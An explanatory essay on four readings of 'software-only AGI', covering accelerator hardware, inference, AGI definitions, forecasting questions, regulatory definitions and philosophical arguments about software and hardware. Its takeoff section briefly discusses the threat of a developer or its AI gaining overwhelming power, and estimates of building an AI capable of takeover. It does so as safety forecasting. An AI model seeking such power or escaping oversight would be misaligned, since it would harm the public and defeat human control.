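# Software-only AGI: what the phrase can mean, and whether added accelerator hardware changes it

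## What AGI, software, hardware and accelerators are

"Software-only AGI" is a loose name for artificial general intelligence whose abilities come from programs rather than special machinery. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The name is hard to apply to, for example, a program that does mathematics, office work and research as well as a person does, but needs a PC with a special card to run at a useful speed. The card carries a chip that does the program's arithmetic very fast. Without it, the program still runs, but too slowly to be useful. One could call this software-only AGI because everything the system has learned is in a file that anyone can copy, or reject the name because the file is useless to a person without the card.

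Both answers are defensible, since the phrase has no settled definition. It can mean a system without a robot body, a portable program, a system that runs on computers already in use, or an advance that comes from better software alone. The closest established term is "software-only singularity". The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen define it roughly as growth that keeps speeding up because AI systems do more and more of the AI software research, while the compute used for that research stays fixed. (Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips.) The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply "software-only" to an "intelligence explosion" in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In both phrases, "software-only" describes where the improvement comes from and does not specify what the finished system needs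 to run, so a software-only singularity could happen entirely inside data centres full of special chips.

The card matters to a forecaster mostly because it has to be made in a factory, whereas a file costs almost nothing to copy. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked readers of the online forum LessWrong which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. One respondent proposed the degree to which an AGI depends on unusual hardware. The examples ranged from an algorithm that gains perhaps 10% from a custom chip to one that runs a trillion times faster on a room-sized quantum computer that only one company knows how to make. The respondent thought that if an AGI needed a strange new chip to run at reasonable cost, it would be somewhat less far-fetched to hope that governments could control who runs it, at least for a couple of years.

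### AGI, and the claims that it has arrived

The term AGI dates to 1997 and came into wider use around 2002. It marks a contrast with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which can do only one task. There is little agreement on how many tasks a system must handle to count as AGI, which people it must match, or whether physical work is included. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about using AI, sets a limited standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), which is that the system must equal most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. He points out that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, since computer work is only part of them. By that standard, he judged Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, to be "almost" AGI in November 2026, with gaps that he found harder to describe than the simple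 errors of earlier models.

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" in a post that Fox Business reproduced in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman also called the concept "blurry" in an interview that PC Gamer quotes in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

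The question about the card arises for any system that meets whichever standard one picks, so it does not depend on who is right here. The claims are still relevant to it, because Huang's post also gave a figure for the hardware. Huang sells chips and has an obvious reason to mention them, but OpenAI gives the same figure. According to Axios, it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. If Astra is an AGI, making it took a huge amount of special hardware, whatever a copy of it may need to run.

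### What happens when a trained model answers a question

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a program with the instructions for using them. Both are stored as files. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights, for anyone to download and run on their own hardware or on Amazon's cloud (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). If each weight takes up one byte, the weights fill about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive but is dozens of times the working memory of an ordinary laptop.

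When a user types a question, the program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The processor multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer of weights, and so on through all the layers. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and goes through the layers again for the token after that.

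As a rule of thumb, each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses 10 billion weights needs about 20 billion operations to produce one token, perhaps three quarters of a word. Any processor can multiply and add, but the number of operations makes the job hard. Special chips are good at it because most of the operations within a layer do not have to wait for one another, so thousands of small circuits can work on them at the same time.

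Fetching a model's weights from memory often limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. The chip has to fetch weights for every token the model generates, so the speed of that transfer largely determines how fast the model answers, as Computertrends explains in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount of data to transfer. Before generating an answer, the chip can process all the tokens of the question together in a phase called prefill, which requires mainly arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode, which requires mainly fast memory.

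Amazon has built hardware around this difference. Its Trainium3 chip handles prefill, and a newer chip, Trainium3SR, handles decode, with a faster kind of memory on the chip itself. According to Amazon's own figures, reported by Computertrends, Ergo produces just over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. The added chip sped up a model that already worked. Adding the card to the PC is the same situation on a smaller scale, though there the gain would have to be large enough to make a useless system usable.

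### Two senses of "software"

So far, software has meant the weights and the program, and hardware has meant the processor, the memory and the wiring between them. Forecasters often use "software" more broadly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought counts every source of AI progress except additional compute as software. This includes better algorithms, better training data, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular uses), scaffolding (the surrounding code that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and techniques that give a model longer to work on an answer.

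Software progress in this wider sense can still depend on special hardware. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how fast competing systems can train the same models. In its November 2026 round, AMD got about 20% more speed out of the same hardware by tuning the software, and Nvidia got between 20% and 85% more, depending on the model, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. But the engineers tuned the software for particular chips, so the gains would not necessarily carry over to an ordinary PC.

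### Training and running

Training produces the weights. A program shows the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or giving helpful answers. Training the largest models takes months of computing, according to *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck's report on Amazon's December 2026 cloud conference. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to produce answers.

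Training a model and running it need very different amounts of hardware. Large models often no longer fit in the memory of one chip or even one server, and finishing the training in weeks requires spreading it over thousands of chips anyway. The biggest entry in the benchmark that Hardwareluxx describes linked 10,240 Nvidia chips, and the Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000. A single running copy needs only enough chips to hold its weights and the data it stores about the conversation, which for a model of Ergo's size means a handful of the best chips. Companies fill data centres with running models because they serve millions of users at once.

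Asking what hardware an AGI "needs" can blur the difference between training it and running it. Haiku (2025), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked forecasters there *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* In late 2025 the forecast stood at 5%, but only 13 people had taken part, so the number deserves little weight. The question is about training, so an AGI that took 100,000 GPUs to train could count as a "no" and still run on a PC with one card. The example at the start of this section concerns running.

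### The range of chips

A general-purpose computer, such as a PC, phone or server, can run any program given enough memory and time. Its main chip is a CPU, or central processing unit, which works through a program's instructions a few at a time and uses much of its circuitry and energy to fetch and decode them. An accelerator is a chip built to do some kinds of calculation much faster than a general-purpose processor. It does less fetching and decoding because it applies one instruction to many numbers, or because the calculation is built into its circuits. The more closely a chip fits one calculation, the faster and more energy-efficient it tends to be, and the less useful it is for anything else.

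| Chip | What it suits | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Any program, a few steps at a time | Every ordinary computer |
| GPU (graphics processing unit) | The same calculation on many numbers at once; originally for drawing images | Gaming PCs, add-on cards, AI data centres |
| ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium | One family of calculations, fixed at manufacture | Mostly the data centres of large cloud companies |
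| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | Circuits that the owner can reconfigure after manufacture | Specialised equipment and small production runs |
| NPU (neural processing unit) | The arithmetic of AI models at low power | Inside the main chip of many phones and laptops |

Engineers have built special hardware for AI since at least the late 1970s, when they made "Lisp machines", computers designed to speed up AI programs written in the language Lisp. An extreme current example is a chip made by the startup Taalas with the weights of one model etched into its silicon instead of stored in a file. The chip has reached up to 17,000 tokens a second, but it cannot run any other model, and the model it has cannot be updated.

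Neural processing units (NPUs) also blur the line between an ordinary computer and one with an accelerator. Consumer processors began to include NPUs in 2017, so a buyer of a new laptop may own an AI accelerator without having chosen one. An add-on module is an accelerator that somebody attaches to an ordinary computer as a card, a stick or a separate chip. Its circuits can be much like those of an NPU, and the main difference is whether the owner had to get the accelerator separately.

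Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained and run on accelerators. Anthropic (2026) states that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which differ considerably in design. A frontier model therefore need not be tied to one maker's chips, although moving it takes work because much of the industry has written its programs around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Amazon is trying to make the switch to Trainium easier, as Goldstuck reports. The supply of accelerators is also growing quickly, so any statement about what "existing hardware" can do needs a date. Amazon's cloud division says it installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, which comes to more than two million a year.

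### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Its speed matters for safety because people find many faults in AI systems by watching them go wrong, and because laws, inspections and international agreements take months or years to arrange. If takeoff lasted a few weeks, one developer, or its AI, could gain overwhelming power before anyone outside reacted. If it lasted ten years, people would have time to make mistakes and try again.

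Hardware could affect takeoff speed, one of the examples Kokotajlo and Nabeshima gave at the start of their poll. Greenblatt and Mallen argue that if developers first had to use AI to expand chip production massively, the time it takes to build factories would slow takeoff, and suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, could gain influence over it. One card in one PC is a far smaller requirement. It would cause little delay if millions of people already owned the card, but it could delay widespread use for years if no factory yet made it.

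## Four things "software-only AGI" can mean

The four readings of "software-only AGI" each rule out something different, and one system can satisfy some of them and fail others.

Under the bodiless reading, an AGI is software-only if it can do cognitive work without a robot body. Cognitive work is roughly what a person could do through a screen, keyboard, microphone and loudspeaker. A system that proves theorems and keeps a company's accounts from a data centre qualifies, however many chips it uses, but a household robot that can reason only while it moves around a house does not.

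Under the program reading, an AGI is software-only if someone can copy it as a file and run the copy on any general-purpose computer with enough memory and storage. Speed doesn't matter, so a copy that takes a week to answer still counts. A system would fail this test only if it kept what it had learned in a form that nobody could read out. For example, a computer might learn by changing the electrical properties of its own parts, which differ slightly from machine to machine. If no instrument could measure those changes precisely enough, the system's abilities would be lost with the machine. The Taalas chip has one model's weights etched into its silicon, but that model still qualifies because its weights existed as a file before anyone made the chip.

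The installed-hardware reading adds a speed requirement. In this sense, an AGI is software-only if it runs at a useful speed on computers already in use, without needing new chips first. Anyone who uses this reading has to specify which computers count and on what date. A model that needs a handful of the best data-centre chips qualifies if cloud companies' machines count, but not if only home PCs do. The date matters because better software can make an old machine sufficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI finding that image-recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power that those in 2012 needed to get the same results. A machine that was 18 times too slow for the job in 2012 could therefore do it in 2017 with the same hardware.

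The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that a program can go from one machine to thousands with hardly any supply chain, "if the machines already exist". He also warns that software still typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, because many businesses wait to see how it works for others or do not want to change their habits. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and commercial versions did not ship until 15 years later. An AGI that runs on hardware already installed would therefore not have to wait for factories to build more, but it would still have to wait for businesses to adopt it. That wait could be shorter than it was for Unix, since an AGI could do some of the work of fitting itself into a business.

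The fixed-compute reading applies to an advance, not to a finished system. An advance is software-only if it comes from better software while the total amount of compute stays constant. Developers may use as much of their existing compute as they like, so long as the total does not grow. Forethought's report gives GPT-3 as an example of an advance that fails this condition and ChatGPT as one that comes much closer to meeting it. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra compute turned a model that mostly produced incoherent text into one that could hold a conversation and write working code. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying the existing model GPT-3.5 for dialogue and giving it a convenient interface. Forethought does not expect hardware to stay constant, but its researchers make that assumption to see how far better software alone could take AI.

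### AGI with and without a body

The bodiless reading makes sense only if a system can be an AGI without doing physical work, and researchers disagree about that. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI or similar concepts, most of which concerned cognitive tasks. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five tests, one of which requires a robot because the system must work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

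OpenAI's charter doesn't make clear whether AGI must be able to do physical work. It defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which could include laying bricks and cleaning hotels. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can close a division for many reasons.

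Morris and colleagues concluded that physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. On their scale, a "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and in September 2023 they judged that no public system had reached that level. They allowed that a system might have to act in the physical world to gain the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require, as a child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things. Developers would then need to use a robot during development, even though the finished system wouldn't have to do anything physical to qualify as an AGI.

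Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the cognitive approach into a score. Their definition requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They divide these abilities into ten components, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and test them with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. Each component is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

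Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move a machine). They took their components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, but the theory does not require this exclusion. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the same tradition, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical skill and speed. A psychologist who uses the full list could accept every score that Hendrycks and colleagues report and still object that they left out part of human ability.

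The best argument for leaving it out is that a person who becomes completely paralysed keeps their general intelligence and can still reason, plan and learn a language. The argument works well for a finished system's abilities. It is weaker for how the system acquired them, since the paralysed person may have spent decades learning through a working body, and Morris and colleagues left open the possibility that this kind of learning is needed.

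Even with the body left out, the score depends on hardware. One of the ten components is speed, which covers reading rate, reaction time and the quick use of a mouse pointer. The same weights could earn those points on a fast chip but not on a slow one. Suppose a system would get full marks in a data centre, but a copy of it on a PC runs a thousand times more slowly. The copy has the same knowledge and can work out everything that the original can, but it would score 90% at best and so would not be an AGI. It would also lose points for conversation, which has to flow without long delays. Someone who accepts both this definition and the program reading would have to say that the PC holds a complete copy of an AGI but is not an AGI.

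Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) avoid that result in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind. Their framework has ten cognitive faculties and leaves out speed because speed depends partly on the hardware and the network. They recommend measuring it separately, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Burnell and colleagues are less clear about bodies than the 2023 paper, although several people worked on both. One of their faculties is "generation", the ability to produce outputs such as text, speech and actions, which includes motor control of a body or robotic actuators. They expect touch and smell to be useful for jobs such as cooking, but do not cover them in detail because it is unclear how much they matter for intelligent behaviour. A system that could not steer a robot might still beat the median person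 on generation overall if it wrote, spoke and used a computer well enough. That would depend on how an examiner combines the scores within the faculty, which Burnell and colleagues do not specify.

### The forecasting question with a model car in it

Metaculus asks its users when developers will announce the first general AI system, and a system without robotic skills cannot qualify. Manifold, another forecasting site, gives the full criteria in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send it text, images and audio and try hard to identify it as a machine. It must also score high on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

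The question concerns "a single unified software system", even though that system has to build a model car. It has to do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the robot arm is equipment attached for the test. Forecasters therefore have to predict a program that can control a body, whether or not it normally has one. "Unified" rules out a chatbot and a separate robot controller merely bundled together. For example, the system should be able to report its progress and name the parts in front of it while it builds the car.

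The question can resolve without the public seeing the car. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen. In the last two cases, forecasters would be betting partly on whom the judges believe.

An older copy of an easier Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, also specifies a single unified software system but requires no robotics. The system must pass a less demanding Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A program could do all this through text, images and game controls. Metaculus therefore uses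 the same phrase whether or not the system must be able to do physical work.

A body matters to a forecast mainly because somebody has to build it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine robots that can do most of the manual tasks people can do. Billions of people do physical work, so demand for these robots would be almost unlimited, but building them would take factories and a supply of components. An AGI that does only cognitive work could take on new jobs as fast as its owners could find chips to run copies, while one that also had to do manual work would be limited by robot production as well.

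### Three systems, four answers

The differences between the four readings are easiest to see when all four are applied to the same systems. Each system below is assumed to meet whichever standard of AGI the reader prefers, apart from any requirement for physical work.

Suppose first that a company trains a frontier model with more compute than it used for the previous one and runs it in data centres it already operates. The model needs no body, and anyone with its weights and enough memory could run a copy. It also works at a useful speed on computers already in use, if data centres count. But the advance fails the fixed-compute condition, because the added compute may explain part of the improvement.

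Suppose a robot learns only by handling objects and cannot reason when its computer is disconnected from its body. The computer is an ordinary PC, and the robot's makers turned a clumsy early version into an AGI by improving the learning method on that same PC. The bodiless reading excludes this system and the other three include it, though its inclusion under the program reading means little, because a copy of the file would run on any similar PC but do nothing useful without a robot attached.

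If the makers had succeeded by building a thousand more robots to gather experience, it would be unclear whether the result was software-only in the fixed-compute sense. Forethought groups larger amounts of data with added compute but counts better techniques for obtaining good data as software, and the extra robots would probably provide both more data and a better way of obtaining it.

A brain emulation is a program that simulates a particular brain closely enough to think as its owner does. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Suppose researchers have the brain scan and the program but have to wait for a new supercomputer, larger than any in use, before the emulation runs at a useful speed. It meets the bodiless condition because it can work through a text connection without a robot, and it meets the program condition because its files can be copied to any computer with enough memory.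 It fails the other two because it needed a new machine and more compute.

| System | Bodiless | Program | Installed-hardware | Fixed-compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in a data centre, trained with more compute than the last one | Yes | Yes | Yes for data centres, no for home PCs | No |
| Robot that learns and reasons only through its body, improved on the same PC | No | Yes | Yes for the computer, though the body still needs a factory | Yes |
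| Brain emulation that had to wait for a larger supercomputer | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Small changes to a case can reverse an answer. If the supercomputer had been running for years and the researchers had been waiting for a good brain scan instead, the emulation would meet the installed-hardware and fixed-compute conditions too. Its arrival would then count as software progress in Forethought's broad sense, even if a better microscope made the scan possible.

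All three systems count as software-only under the program reading, as any digital system would, so a prediction that AGI will be software-only in that sense says very little. (Whether any system that runs on hardware is "only" software is a separate objection.) The PC that needs an added card, the example from the start, also clearly counts as software-only under the bodiless and program readings. It is a hard case only for the installed-hardware reading, where the answer depends on whether the card counts as part of a computer already in use.

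### Where regulators drew the line

Regulators have had to separate software from machines for practical reasons. In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defined "software as a medical device" as software that serves medical purposes "without being part of a hardware medical device". IMDRF (2013) adds in a note that such software can run on general-purpose platforms. The FDA, the American regulator, has adopted the definition. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* distinguishes such software from software that is integral to a device and from software that companies use to make or maintain devices. By this standard, a program that searches scans for tumours on a hospital's PC would be a medical device in its own right, while the code inside an insulin pump would be part of the pump.

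This test is closest to the program reading, because the software has to do its job apart from any one special machine. But the test depends on what the hardware is for, not on how fast or common it is. If the tumour program needed an expensive GPU, it would presumably still be software as a medical device, because a GPU is not medical equipment. A forecaster therefore cannot use the regulators' distinction to work out whether enough suitable computers exist.

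The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of a list of techniques. The final Act replaced "software" with "machine-based system". SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the full definition, under which the system operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

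The Commission explained the new term in *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). An AI system has to be "computationally driven and based on machine operations", and the machines it relies on can include many hardware or software components. Quantum computers count too, although they work very differently from ordinary ones. *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), from the law blog Privacy World, lists processors, memory and interfaces as hardware, and code, algorithms and models as software.

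Under the final wording, an AI system is "machine-based" whether a company sells it as a download, as a chip with the weights etched into it or inside a robot. The Commission still used the older language in its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, where it wrote that the guidelines would help people decide whether "a software system" is an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to update them as new cases come up.

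The two approaches probably differ because the regulators had different problems, neither of which required predicting how fast AI would improve. Medical regulators already had rules for devices and needed to decide how to treat a program that wasn't part of one. The EU wanted to cover AI in any form, and a definition limited to software could have led to disputes about products that combine software and hardware.

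### The reading a forecast needs

A forecaster estimating how fast takeoff could be usually needs the fixed-compute reading, because it separates progress that has to wait for factories to make more chips from progress that does not. An AGI could be bodiless, easy to copy and able to run in existing data centres, and still improve slowly if every improvement required more chips. To estimate how widely people could use a finished AGI in its first year, the forecaster needs the installed-hardware reading, and has to specify a date and a kind of computer.

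Even people who have takeoff in mind can confuse similar conditions. Greenblatt and Mallen prefer to ask whether a developer could build an AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. This condition is looser than fixed compute because a developer could meet it by buying many more of the chips that factories already make, which is known as hardware overhang. They think there is about a 75% chance that this is feasible, provided that AI clearly surpasses top human experts before 2040. In the comments on their post, a reply defending the estimate gives only about a 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible with compute truly fixed. The two numbers are compatible because there are more ways to meet the looser condition. But if two people each gave one of them as the chance of "software-only" takeoff, they would appear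 to disagree by 25 percentage points.

Forecasts of AGI itself have the same problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the questions behind several well-known forecasts, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's (XPT). The XPT's criteria for advanced AI are stricter than those of Metaculus's easier question and less strict than those of its harder one. Other forecasts concern "human-level machine intelligence", which has to outperform people at every task, or "transformative AI", which could complement people at some tasks. Two forecasters with identical expectations could publish dates years apart because only one forecaster's question includes the model-car task.

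When someone claims that AGI has arrived, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recommends settling the definition before arguing about what the system can do. But even careful definitions leave gaps. Those based on psychological tests, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', do not specify whether a system may depend on a person to prompt it.

The same remedy works for "software-only". Two forecasters might both expect an AGI in 2030 that runs in data centres and that anyone with the file and enough memory could copy. Both also expect that its developers will have needed ten times as many chips as they have now. When asked whether it will be software-only, one thinks of the file and says yes, and the other thinks of the chips and says no. They would find no evidence to settle their disagreement, because they expect exactly the same events. If they had been asked whether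 the developers could build it without more chips, both would have said no.

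## The argument that all software runs on hardware

A third forecaster might refuse to answer either version of the question, on the grounds that every program needs a machine and so no AGI could ever be software-only. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. Every running program is a physical process inside some machine.
2. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it.
3. Therefore no AGI consists of software alone.
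4. Therefore "software-only AGI" is a meaningless phrase.

The objection is right up to step 3. A model cannot prove theorems while its weights sit on an unplugged drive. A program compiled for a laptop's Intel processor will not run directly on the processor in most phones, which decodes the same bytes as different instructions.

Step 4 would follow only if "software-only" meant "without any hardware", and none of the four readings means that. "Only" excludes something specific, just as "cash-only" excludes cards. Each reading of "software-only" excludes one of the following: a robot body, abilities that nobody can copy out of a machine, a wait for new chips, or growth in compute. Step 3 establishes that an AGI needs some machine, but not whether it needs one particular machine, needs one kind of machine, or could use any of the billions already in use.

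A better version of the objection is that, even if all this is true, the line between software and hardware is arbitrary. If it is, a classification that relies on the line would give a forecaster no information.

### Where software ends

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that the distinction between software and hardware is pragmatic rather than ontological, meaning that it reflects how people divide up their work and not two kinds of thing in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* summarises his case. Every program has some physical form, even if only a sheet of paper, and engineers wired some early programs directly into the machine. Different professions also draw the line in different places. A programmer may think of software as algorithms and source code, while a circuit engineer may call many physical parts of the machine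 software.

Chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, such as FPGAs, are a good example of Moor's point. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) gives two ways to describe a reconfigured chip: as a different physical machine, or as the same machine with a different program.

But distinguishing hardware from software can still be useful in practice. It takes many months to design and manufacture a chip, as the same paper points out, whereas a programmer can design and test an algorithm in a day. Forecasters care about this difference in time, so if the owner of an FPGA can download a new configuration overnight, it doesn't matter to the forecast whether the configuration is "really" hardware.

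In 1988, Peter Suber went further than Moor and argued that hardware is itself a kind of software. He defined software as any pattern that something could read and execute. Every physical object has a definite structure, and we can always imagine a language in which that structure would be a program. Bricks and GPUs would therefore be software. Every AGI would also be software-only by definition, which would help a forecaster no more than concluding that none is.

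Imagining a language for bricks doesn't provide a machine that reads them, which is a problem for Suber's argument. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) discusses a similar claim by John Searle about running programs. Searle argued that the molecules in a wall could count as running the WordStar word processor if we may match their states to the program's states however we like. A common answer is that the match also has to hold for things that could have happened but didn't. Pressing a different key on a real computer running WordStar produces a different letter, but it doesn't change the wall's molecules in the way the program would require.

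Timothy Colburn distinguished software from hardware but called software a "concrete abstraction". It is concrete because it always has some physical form, and abstract because programmers usually ignore circuit details and write for any machine that can run the program. Nurbay Irmak objected that nothing can both have a location and lack one. He considers software an abstract artifact that exists in time but not in space, and that ceases to exist only when all the copies are gone, its authors are dead and nobody else remembers the algorithm. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between these accounts, since both allow the same program to run on different machines, which is all the program reading requires.

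William Duncan's account is more useful because it limits what step 2 can prove. He points out that a program is also a specification the machine has to meet. If a computer runs a correct addition program and prints 2 + 2 = 5, people conclude that the computer is faulty, not that the program has changed. Step 2 is correct that what happens depends on the machine, but engineers test machines against the program and reject those that fail.

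### Bennett's "computational dualism"

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, defends a much stronger form of step 2. He argues that the concept of intelligent software is flawed because hardware determines what software does. René Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body. Bennett thinks AI researchers make a similar mistake, which he calls "computational dualism", when they imagine a software mind controlling a hardware body.

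Bennett writes the success of a system as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the program, f2 is the hardware that interprets it, and f3 is the environment in which the system pursues its goals. For example, let f1 be a program that outputs the number 1, f2 a robot's controller, and f3 a corridor with a charger at the left end. The robot reaches the charger if the controller turns left when it receives a 1, but the same program fails with a controller that turns right. One therefore cannot rank programs by f1 alone, and Bennett concludes that any claim about a program's performance is subjective until someone specifies f2.

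His main evidence is a result about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it in full. Program length has to be measured relative to a reference machine, because a program that takes 100 bits in one machine's language may take 200 in another's. The usual choice is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

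Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly. They also examined Legg-Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Changing the reference machine changes which environments count as simple, so it can change which agent scores higher. AIXI gets the top score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

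### The reply from the invariance theorem

The standard reply is that the choice of machine changes the length of programs by no more than a fixed amount. Let K_V(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes machine V print the data x. To get the same output from another machine, U, one can give U an interpreter, which is a program that makes U imitate V, followed by V's shortest program for x. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

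K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. Swapping the machines gives a limit in the other direction, with its own constant. This result is called the invariance theorem. It also applies to an ideal predictor that uses program length to guess the next item in a sequence. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, changing the reference machine shifts the limit on the number of wrong guesses only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

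The theorem is more reassuring when c is small. An emulator that lets one ordinary processor run another's programs might be a few megabytes, which is negligible beside the 1.1 terabytes of a model like Ergo. But suppose c is a million bits, and two explanations of some data take 100 and 200 bits on machine V. Under the theorem, U could need a million more bits than V for the first explanation and no more for the second, which would reverse their order. Bennett's claim that changing the machine does not change which explanation a predictor ranks as most plausible is therefore safe to assume only when there is enough data to outweigh c.

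One could require the reference machine to be "natural", for example in the sense that some standard machine can imitate it with a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone then has to choose the standard machine.

A forecaster can't infer running time from c, even when c is small. The theorem concerns only the length of a program in bits, so U could imitate V with a very short interpreter and still take a million times as long. It therefore supports the program reading, in which speed doesn't matter, but doesn't help with the installed-hardware reading.

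The reply also fails for AIXI itself, since Leike and Hutter knew of no invariance theorem for it. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the next item in the sequence whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose the reference machine has a very short program for a world in which any action except sitting still leads to zero reward forever. AIXI would give that world a lot of weight, so it might sit still forever and never find out that it was in a different world.

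Bennett is right that this is a serious problem for theories of ideal intelligence, but it is weak evidence about hardware. AIXI's reference machine is part of the agent's definition, because it sets the agent's starting assumptions. A rough version of AIXI with a particular reference machine written into its code would, given enough time, choose the same actions on a laptop as in a data centre, because changing the processor would not change the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's result therefore concerns what an agent assumes at the start, and it applies to chips only by analogy. Bennett calls his own use of functions "informal".

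The corridor example does concern hardware, but engineers routinely solve the problem by holding f2 constant. They do this with an instruction set, which is a fixed list of the commands a processor accepts and what each one does. Two processors with the same instruction set can have very different circuits and still produce the same results from the same program. If ten million machines implement the same f2, anyone can compare programs on them, and the comparison is objective for all of those machines.

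Bennett also argues that software is nothing more than a configuration of hardware. Two computers that match in every physical detail, down to each bit, must contain the same software, but the same software can also exist on computers that differ in almost every physical detail. This is why people can copy programs, and it remains true even if a program is only ever a configuration of some machine.

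Bennett would prefer to drop the distinction and write f2(f3(f1)), where f2 now stands for the laws of nature, f3 for the environment that runs on them, and f1 for a mind that is part of that environment. Within this framework he derives an upper limit on intelligence that no finite physical system can reach, and he suggests that AGI will therefore be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have thought. The limit may well exist, but human brains would fall below it too, and Bennett does not work out by how much. An AGI could fall well short of the limit and still be far more capable than any person.

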